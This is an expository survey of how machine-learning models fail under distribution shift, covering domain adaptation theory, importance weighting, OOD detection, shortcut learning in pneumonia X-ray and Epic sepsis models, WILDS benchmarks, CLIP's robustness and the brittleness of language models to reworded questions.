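Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon product reviews, training classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Their classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and they had 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000, the extra term comes to about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing it below 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type. They had far too little data for a full bound to be meaningful, so they used an approximation.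 It left out this term on the grounds that the unlabelled samples were large, ignored $\lambda$ as negligible for reviews, and used an estimate that can only understate the divergence. Even so, when they trained on reviews of books or DVDs and tested on clothing, the distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

The theory did better at ranking sources of training data. Models trained on reviews of product types with a larger measured divergence from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews. The divergence is therefore a reasonable guide to which of several hospitals' data to train on, but it does not show that any of the resulting models is safe to use.

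### Why no cleverer method removes the extra terms

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no algorithm can in general do without the divergence or $\lambda$, even with unlabelled data from the target and under covariate shift, where $P(Y \mid X)$ is the same in the source and the target. A small divergence is not enough on its own to guarantee low error on the target, and neither is a small $\lambda$. In either case, for every learner and any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, there is a way of labelling the target on which the learner's error is at least 50%, with probability at least one half.

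A blood test with results from 1 to 2,000 illustrates the construction. Hospital A's device reports only odd numbers and hospital B's only even ones, with each number equally likely. All of A's patients are healthy. B's patients are either all healthy or all sick, and the learner has no labels from B. It receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Whatever share of B's patients its model classifies as sick, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

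Covariate shift holds here because no result occurs at both hospitals, so none can mean different things at each. If the family consists of rules that call everyone below some cut-off sick, half the divergence is at most 0.001, because two rules disagree on a range of consecutive results, and every such range holds almost equal shares of A's and B's patients. The problem is $\lambda$, which is close to 1 if B's patients are all sick, and nobody can see that without labels from B.

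The other theorem applies the same argument to a narrower range. All the target patients have results in a range where the source has few patients, so whichever way the target patients are labelled, some cut-off rule is nearly right on both source and target. This makes $\lambda$ small, but the divergence is large and the learner is no better off than before.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that their examples still work if every result has some very small probability at both hospitals, so the examples don't depend on a device that reports only odd numbers or on covariate shift holding trivially. The theorems describe worst cases and don't show that real hospitals resemble them. They do show that covariate shift, which much of the literature treats as the key assumption, is a weak one. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together give a guarantee without covariate shift, but covariate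 shift combined with only one of them gives none.

Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows a similar result under much stronger assumptions. The total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled and drawn from the target distribution, and such examples are often easy to collect.

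By contrast, one labelled patient from B, the target, would settle the blood-test example, just as one labelled X-ray settled the meaning of the stamp. In a calculation with values close to those of the review experiment, the best choice under Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' theory is to drop the source data altogether once there are about 3,130 labelled target reviews.

### Importance weighting

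The standard repair for covariate shift is importance weighting, which makes the training examples count in the proportions in which they will occur in use. It has three steps:

1. Estimate, for each training input $x$, the ratio $w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x)$, which is how many times more common that input is in the target than in the source. The classifier that tells the two hospitals apart can supply it. If the samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability $c$ of coming from the target, the ratio is $c/(1-c)$.
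2. Multiply each training example's loss by its ratio.
3. Train the model to make the weighted average loss small.

The method works because, under covariate shift, the weighted average over the source equals the plain average over the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

In the bedside example, each bedside X-ray gets a weight of $0.50/0.05 = 10$ and each department X-ray a weight of $0.50/0.95$, or about 0.53. Applying these weights to the first hospital's test results changes the 3.4% to 16%.

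Weighting makes the estimate less precise. If the test set has 2,000 X-rays, the 100 bedside ones now make up half of the average. A common rule of thumb divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares, and by this measure the estimate is only about as precise as one from 380 equally weighted images. With ten bedside X-rays instead of 100, that number would fall to about 40. With none, the method fails completely, because there are no bedside X-rays to weight. The equation above holds only under coverage, the condition that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. Aaronson and colleagues remark that most cases of interest may fail this condition, because the target can contain inputs that never occurred in training.

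Weighting can also make predictions worse when the covariate shift assumption is false. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give a pair of examples. Suppose a test result runs from 0 to 100, source patients are spread evenly over that range, and all are sick except those between 70 and 90. All the target patients are above 90. A learner that must use a single cut-off, with everyone below it classed as sick, does best on the source with a cut-off of 70. It then classes every target patient as healthy. If the target patients are in fact sick, as source patients with the same results are, the unweighted model is always wrong, and weighting corrects it completely. If they are healthy, the unweighted model is always right and the weighted one is always wrong. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot use them to determine whether to weight.

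Weighting mattered in that example because no single cut-off fits the true pattern. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a result by Ge and colleagues that ordinary unweighted training also works on the target if the model family does contain the true relation between input and output and the source data are informative enough to identify it.

### What unlabelled data can reveal

Hospitals usually have plenty of new X-rays long before anyone confirms the diagnoses, but in principle they can detect a change in the inputs from the images alone. If a classifier can tell this year's X-rays from last year's better than chance on images it was not trained on, their distribution has changed. This does not show that the diagnostic model has become worse, because the classifier would pick up a new scanner's logo in the corner as readily as a new disease.

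Monitoring a model's inputs and predictions cannot detect a pure concept shift. Suppose a model predicts whether the usual antibiotic will cure a patient, and the local bacteria become resistant. The same kinds of patients arrive with the same kinds of X-rays, so $P(X)$ is unchanged. The predictions depend only on the inputs, so their distribution is unchanged too. If an alarm based on these data has a false alarm in 5% of months when nothing has changed, it will also go off in 5% of months after the bacteria become resistant. No improvement to the alarm can alter this, because the data have the same distribution in both situations.

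A few labels are enough to show whether the error rate has risen. Suppose the hospital follows up 50 patients and raises the alarm if the model was wrong about ten or more. If the error rate has risen from 10% to 30%, this test will catch the change about 96% of the time. If the rate is still 10%, the test will give a false alarm about 2.5% of the time. The obstacle in practice is that the hospital has to wait to find out who recovered.

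### Recognizing a single unfamiliar input

A model could also abstain on individual inputs that look unlike its training data, which requires out-of-distribution detection. The learner receives examples only from the training distribution, and must later tell whether a new input comes from that distribution or from some other, unknown one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves several theorems on when this is impossible and gives conditions under which it is possible.

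If familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, perfect detection is impossible. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a lack of overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a 2022 conjecture by Fang and colleagues. For any finite set of training examples, infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions remain possible, and no single detector does well on all of them.

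Detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies further than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector can use this gap by accepting only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. The number of examples needed to make these rejections rare depends on the unknown distribution, so developers cannot set it in advance unless they also know a limit on how spread out the familiar inputs are. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for distributions that do not overlap and have smooth densities.

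They suggest that detectors do reasonably well on standard benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties of this kind. That seems plausible, but it is not very reassuring for a hospital, because a photo whose corner pixel has turned yellow is extremely close to the original in pixel space, and a detector that relies on a gap there would miss it.

### Robustness to many shifts and causal knowledge

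The results so far concern a model that meets one new distribution. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, conclude that a system that can cope with a great many distributions must have learned a causal model. A causal model describes which variables directly influence which others, and how strongly, so it can be used to calculate what happens when somebody changes one of the variables.

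How a model should adapt to a shift can depend on which variable causes which. Suppose a model estimates the risk of pneumonia from body temperature, and a ward starts giving every patient a drug that lowers temperature by 1.5 degrees. Since pneumonia causes fever, the model should add 1.5 degrees to each reading. If fever caused pneumonia, the drug would prevent some cases, and the model should use the lower readings unchanged. Records of temperature and diagnosis from before the drug are equally consistent with both causal directions. The change is a covariate shift if fever causes pneumonia and a concept shift if pneumonia causes fever. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the transfer problem. Unlabelled data can sometimes help to solve it. If a vaccination campaign makes pneumonia rarer and temperatures on the ward then fall, that is evidence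 that pneumonia causes fever.

In their formal setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff, or utility. Someone then alters the environment through local interventions, which set a variable to a fixed value or move it by a rule that ignores the other variables, as the fever drug does. The agent learns which alteration took place but gets no retraining. Its regret is the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best possible. Richens and Everitt prove three things:

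- If the agent decides optimally under every mixture of such interventions, an observer can reconstruct from its decisions the full causal model of everything that affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes.
- If its regret is small, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Weak causal links may be missing from it.
- Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out a good decision for each of these shifts.

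The reconstruction uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. For example, treating a patient might gain 3 units of utility under intervention A and lose 1 unit under intervention B. An agent that knows A occurs with probability $q$, and B otherwise, should treat once $q$ exceeds 25%. An observer who finds that switching point can infer that the gain is three times the loss. Switching points from enough different mixtures of interventions determine all the probabilities in the causal model.

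The proof needs several assumptions. The result holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones where a variable affects the outcome without ever affecting the best decision. The shifts must be interventions, so a change in how a hospital selects its patients may not count. The agent's decision must not affect the payoff by changing the environment. Diagnosis meets this condition, but treating a patient over several weeks does not. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to such cases.

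It is less clear what "learned a causal model" means. The theorem shows that the agent's decisions across all the shifts, taken together, contain the same information as a causal model. A table listing the right decision for every possible shift would also satisfy the theorem, and few people would say that such a table understands anything. So the theorem does not show that a neural network stores a causal model in any recognizable form or reasons with one.

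The premise is also very demanding, because the agent has to do well under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt concede this and expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would have learned a less complete model. A pneumonia model that only has to stay accurate when the scanner changes may need to encode very little about what causes pneumonia.

Perhaps the theorem's most useful consequence is that if the training data leave the direction of cause and effect open, as the old temperature records do, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts from those data alone. Developers would have to add an experiment, data from a place where somebody intervened, or a causal assumption from outside the data.

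## Failures of deployed predictors when data change

A held-out test covers only the kinds of input in the data it was drawn from, so finding out how well a model works elsewhere requires measuring it there. The best-known measurements date from 2018 to 2021. Newer measurements of a sepsis model used at hundreds of American hospitals show how much has improved since.

### How a shortcut differs from overfitting and noise

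In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the researchers changed the positions, because it had learned a rule about location. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on the training data and on a held-out test from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically from both.

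Developers can detect overfitting with a held-out test from the same source as the training data, but a model that relies on a shortcut passes that test. Random noise in the labels lowers the model's score both on this test and on data from other sources. More data from the same source helps against overfitting and noise, but not against a shortcut that holds throughout that source.

Changing the model can rule out a particular shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule. But the moons were also smaller than the stars, so the network might have counted white pixels instead. Animals also find shortcuts. In one maze experiment, researchers discovered that rats that seemed to distinguish subtle colours were smelling the paint.

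### Pneumonia models and the hospital behind the X-ray

Zech and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on images not used to train any of them.

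The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
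| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of five comparisons, Zech and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly outside the training hospitals. The NIH and Mount Sinai models each did worse on the other's images, and the score of the model trained on both fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

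The last row of the table shows that the model, which scored 0.815 in Indiana, scored only 0.733 within the NIH and 0.805 within Mount Sinai. It was therefore no worse in Indiana than at either training hospital, and the usually quoted fall from 0.931 to 0.815 starts from an inflated figure. If the test set had the same pneumonia rates as the full data, about 73% of the pairs compared to calculate the 0.931 consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ignores the image and scores every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all those pairs right. Zech and colleagues tried that rule, and it achieved an AUC of 0.861.

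A network could easily use the rule, because X-rays contain signs of which hospital took them. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three-quarters of the regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

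To test whether the pneumonia models exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue. Whether they also became worse in Indiana is less certain, because there were so few pneumonia cases there.

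The study used different networks to identify hospitals and to predict pneumonia, and the pneumonia models ranked patients better than chance within each hospital. Geirhos and colleagues overstate the evidence when they write that the pneumonia model identified hospitals almost perfectly and made its predictions without learning much about pneumonia.

Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of files had inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves.

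### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic had developed it on data from three healthcare organizations and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. At the score that triggered alerts in Michigan, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

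The Michigan evaluation used a different definition of sepsis as well as a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start by when a clinician intervened, whereas the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition he considered less meaningful for patients. Because the hospital and the definition changed together, the study cannot show how much each contributed to the gap in performance.

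Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found another cause. They evaluated the model on 77,582 stays in Michigan and varied which of its scores counted:

- With every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87.
- With only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With only the scores from before any sign that doctors were already responding, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

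Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already acted. Scores from early in a stay are also based on less data, which may explain part of the fall. A doctor's order may predict sepsis at every hospital, so a model that relies on it could perform very well in a test at a second hospital while identifying only cases that doctors already suspected. Zech and colleagues raise the same concern about models for a collapsed lung, which may detect the chest tube used to treat the condition.

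Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, about as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of recognizing sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

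This is a real improvement, and the 2021 study no longer describes Epic's current product. But at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model gives no usable score in the first hour without a blood count, and this excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the results, depending on the site. Wong, Currey and colleagues also could not determine how the model performs without local adjustment. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the old version.

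### Gaps on ten research datasets

Hospitals might be unusually difficult for learned models. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes ten datasets from medicine, biology, agriculture, satellite imaging and other fields, each split so that the test data differ from the training data in a realistic way. The researchers trained standard models and compared their performance on familiar and unfamiliar data. The table shows accuracy for six of the ten datasets.

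| Task | What the harder test measures | Familiar data or average | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify genetic changes in cell images | New experimental batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Find heads of wheat in photos | Fields in new places | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
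| Detect toxic online comments | The worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Complete lines of computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A lower score on new data can mean that the new data are harder. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to count. Koh and colleagues checked for this in the cell, wheat and satellite datasets by comparing a model trained on some of the new kind of data with a model that had not seen any. The first model did better on the new data, so a higher score was possible and the second model lacked the right training examples.

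The benchmark does not show how common such drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them. They left out several datasets where the shift did not appreciably reduce performance, including one on recognizing objects seen from cars in different places.

### Training methods built for new domains

Researchers have tried to solve the problem by training on data from several sources, or domains, with methods meant to find what the domains have in common. Koh and colleagues tested three such methods. CORAL pushes the network's internal features to have similar averages and covariances in every domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Group DRO concentrates training on whichever domain currently has the highest loss.

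On most of the datasets, none of these methods clearly beat ordinary training, and some did much worse. In the tumour task, CORAL reached 59.5% at the new hospital, against 70.3% for ordinary training, although results varied by several points between runs. For the cell images, IRM reached 8.2% against 29.9%. The exception was toxic comments, where group DRO raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 56% to 70%. Every group in that test also appeared in the training data, so the method had examples of each to learn from.

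Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already found much the same on image benchmarks. With standardized evaluation and careful tuning, ordinary training matched or beat prominent methods designed for new domains. Every method has settings that researchers must choose, and if they tune these thoroughly for their own method but hardly at all for ordinary training, the comparison partly measures their effort.

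Later work has not overturned the 2020 finding. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites similar results from other benchmarks and an evaluation on ten datasets in which adding unlabelled data often failed to improve on ordinary training. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) calls the 2020 finding pivotal and gives it as the reason for testing methods that combine several types of data. Both papers treat well-tuned ordinary training as the baseline that a new method has to beat.

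Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, give a reason why looking for common patterns can fail. They studied a training objective that encourages a network to keep the features of different classes well separated. When 95% of the water birds in the training photos appeared over water, their network recognized only 10.9% of water birds over land. They also proved that requiring the same solution to be optimal in every training domain does not rule out this failure. If the background matches the bird in nearly all photos from every domain, it looks as stable as the bird itself. A classifier that relies on a background that matches the bird in 99% of training photos will be wrong 99% of the time if the relation reverses in use, even though the photos contain a perfectly reliable feature. The proof covers only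 this objective, not IRM or its relatives.

### Monitoring, recalibration and retraining

Operators of a deployed model can also respond to changes in the data as they occur. The remedies differ in what they repair and how many confirmed outcomes they need.

| Remedy | What it does | Labels needed | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inputs | Warns that the inputs have changed | None | Collecting enough new inputs |
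| Monitoring errors | Shows whether accuracy has fallen | Dozens of recent outcomes, or more for small changes | Waiting for outcomes |
| Recalibration | Corrects probabilities and alert thresholds | Often a hundred or more cases of the disease | Waiting for cases to accumulate |
| Retraining | Can change which patients the model ranks as high-risk | Usually many more, including cases that contradict the old shortcut | Collecting data, training and testing again |

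Monitoring alone does not fix a model, and the model's alerts can distort the results of monitoring. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having a suspected infection if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which can make the alert look correct. This effect was probably small in their study, because sepsis rates did not change after the health systems adopted the new version of the model, and all four had already used alerts from the old one. It could be larger at a hospital introducing its first sepsis model.

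Recalibration keeps the model's ranking of patients and changes the numbers attached to it. Under a label shift that takes pneumonia from 20% of patients to 2%, the odds of pneumonia before anyone sees an X-ray fall from 0.25 to about 0.02, so every patient's odds must shrink by the same factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.02/0.98}{0.20/0.80} \approx \text{old odds} \times 0.082$$

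For a patient with a predicted probability of 80%, the correction lowers the odds from 4 to about 0.33, which is a probability of about 25%. It takes one line of code if the hospital knows the new prevalence. It cannot improve the AUC, because the order of the patients stays the same, so it does not help a model that has lost its ability to separate sick patients from healthy ones.

Hospitals also need to set alert thresholds using their own data. In the 2026 sepsis study, the score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more cases than intended. With 100 confirmed cases, a hospital can estimate the share it catches to within about 10 percentage points, which requires 2,500 patients if 4% develop sepsis. The Michigan hospital sees that many in about nine days, but a hospital with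 20 patients a day would need four months.

Retraining can change how a model ranks patients, and even a hospital that builds its own model may need to retrain it. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a set collected later at the same institution. But retraining can also introduce a new shortcut. If developers add X-rays from a second hospital where pneumonia is rarer, they recreate the conditions in which Zech and colleagues' models used the hospital as a cue. If they sample the data so that pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals, the hospital alone no longer helps predict it.

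It is also not obvious how much of the old model to keep. *Learning the Pareto Frontier of Predictive Models under Distribution Shift* (Dong, Zhao and Lu, 2026) compares using an existing model unchanged, adjusting it with local data and training a new one on local data alone. None is best in every case. The paper's method combines the outputs or internal features of several models, and in its tests this matched or beat the best single option, including for predicting deaths in intensive care. The method still needs labelled patient data from the new site to learn the combination.

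### Whether better testing would have been enough

Some of these failures look more like bad purchasing decisions than a limit of learning. Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them on their own patients. Running Epic's first model for a few months with its scores recorded but hidden from doctors could have revealed its weakness before anybody relied on it. Singh drew a similar lesson and called for more regulatory oversight and for models that outsiders can easily test. The second version also supports this view, since it was better designed, was adjusted locally, and performed much better on the same patients.

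The objection is right about much of the harm. A test can stop a hospital from using a bad model, and it can expose a badly chosen label or an input that reveals the doctor's opinion. But testing does not give the hospital a good model to use instead. The WILDS researchers had no product to sell, knew which domain each example came from and tested methods designed to handle distribution shift, yet models still performed much worse on new domains than on familiar ones. In the datasets where the researchers could check, training on data from the new domain closed part of the gap.

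Local testing also has to continue, since a hospital's patients, scanners and medical habits can change after the test.

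## Whether larger models and broader data remove the failures

Most of the models with well-documented failures were trained on data from one or a few sources. Developers now train much larger models on a large part of the public web, so fewer inputs should be unlike the training data. The evidence only partly supports this.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The best statistical evidence for optimism comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on data from its training distribution and on shifted data. For most pairs of datasets, the results lay close to a straight line after a rescaling:

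$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx s\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 100%, and $s$ and $b$ are constants for each pair of datasets. Among 1,060 models trained to classify small photographs, familiar accuracy explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected test set. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on each model's worst region.

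Suppose $s = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 75% on the new data, and a model with 99% gets about 96%. The drop in accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 3 without anyone studying the shift or designing a method to handle it.

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data from the same source moved it along the line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on shifted data, but did not lift it above that line. Broader data sometimes did more. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from the others on wildlife photos from new camera locations, but the same line as the others on satellite images.

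The pattern failed for the tumour slides in WILDS, where models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals had anywhere from 50% to 95% at a new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation between the two accuracies. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the correlation can become negative when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using irrelevant features, which may do little harm until those features change. Hospital data often have both problems, so hospitals have less reason than most users to rely on the correlation.

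### CLIP and the drawings in its training data

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed less vulnerable to distribution shift than earlier models. Models trained on ImageNet photographs did badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects, but CLIP did well. It learned by matching each image with its own caption, an approach called contrastive learning.

CLIP's robustness advantage could have come from the amount of training data, the distribution of the training images, the captions or the contrastive method. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these explanations separately and concluded that the training distribution accounted for most of the advantage and that the other factors had little or no effect.

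There were still two possible explanations for CLIP's accuracy on drawings. Training on varied photographs might teach a model something general that also works for drawings, or the web might contain so many drawings that they were already familiar to CLIP. An earlier experiment had removed near copies of the test images from the training data, and CLIP's accuracy held up. This ruled out memorized test images as the main explanation, but other drawings remained in the data.

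In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) set out to remove all renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics, from CLIP's training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train and check classifiers. They then used the classifiers to sort about 200 million captioned web images. At least 7.9% of these, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set. The data from the earlier experiment still contained about 12 million renditions. When they trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had accepted as photographs, it did much worse on renditions.

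The photograph collection was smaller than the original, but the 2022 experiments had already found that size mattered little. The sorting also let some other images through: in the checks, 2% to 5% of the images accepted as photographs were something else. Any leftover drawings would have helped the model, so the experiment probably underestimates how much drawings helped CLIP.

Web-scale training made CLIP better at drawings by making them a familiar kind of input. This success gives little reason to expect the same improvement on images that the web lacks, such as scans from a new medical device, because those images are still unfamiliar. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-distribution). That conclusion is too harsh for someone who needs a model for drawings.

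### Rewording questions without changing their meaning

Language models train on such a broad range of text that few benchmark questions are completely unfamiliar to them. The strongest models of 2026 solve problems that no model could solve a year or two earlier, and even smaller models do well on older tests. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026), the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS solved 94% of 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Researchers therefore often test robustness by altering questions that models can already answer.

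*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the answer. The changes were typos, split or merged words, padding with spaces or quotation marks, added personas or emotional phrases, and paraphrasing. In a checked sample, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for five of the eight models.

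| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The larger of the two Llama 3.1 models lost about half as much performance as the smaller one from padding and about a third as much from added phrases, but almost as much from typos. Claude Opus 4.5 was only slightly less sensitive to typos than the larger Llama models.

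These figures are pessimistic, because each comes from the most harmful alteration in its category. Even if every alteration were harmless, scores would vary slightly by chance, and the lowest would look like a loss. GPT-5 also ran with almost no internal reasoning and might have done better with more. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing before it answered raised its accuracy, but the average loss from three word-level alterations fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which the table does not cover.

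Romanou and colleagues also measured how often the wording decides whether an answer is right. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its variance over all questions and wordings splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{question}} + V_{\text{wording}}$$

Part of the variance in correctness comes from some questions being harder than others, and the rest comes from the same question getting right and wrong answers under different wordings. If a model gets 90% of questions right under every wording, 5% wrong under every wording, and the remaining 5% right under half the wordings, then wording accounts for 18% of the variance. In the experiments, wording accounted for over 25% of the variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

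The share due to wording can be high even when the error rate is low. If the model in the example learned to answer the 5% of questions it always failed, its error rate would fall, but the share would rise from 18% to 51%. The result matters most for choosing between models, because a single type of alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

### Word problems with new numbers and extra clauses

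*Brittlebench* keeps the right answer the same, so a model could pass it by recalling the answer from its training data. Changing the numbers in a problem prevents this. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) found that language models of that time lost accuracy when the numbers in GSM8K problems changed, and lost more when an added clause seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer.

Barker and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, using software that rewrites a problem and recalculates the answer. One original problem says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The rewritten version changes "48" to "30" and "half" to "a fifth", so the total changes from 72 to 36. The models had to answer without writing code.

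| Model | 2,000 original GSM8K problems | 732 problems with new numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 94.3% | 87.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70 billion) | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| Gemma4 (31 billion) | 81.4% | 74.2% |

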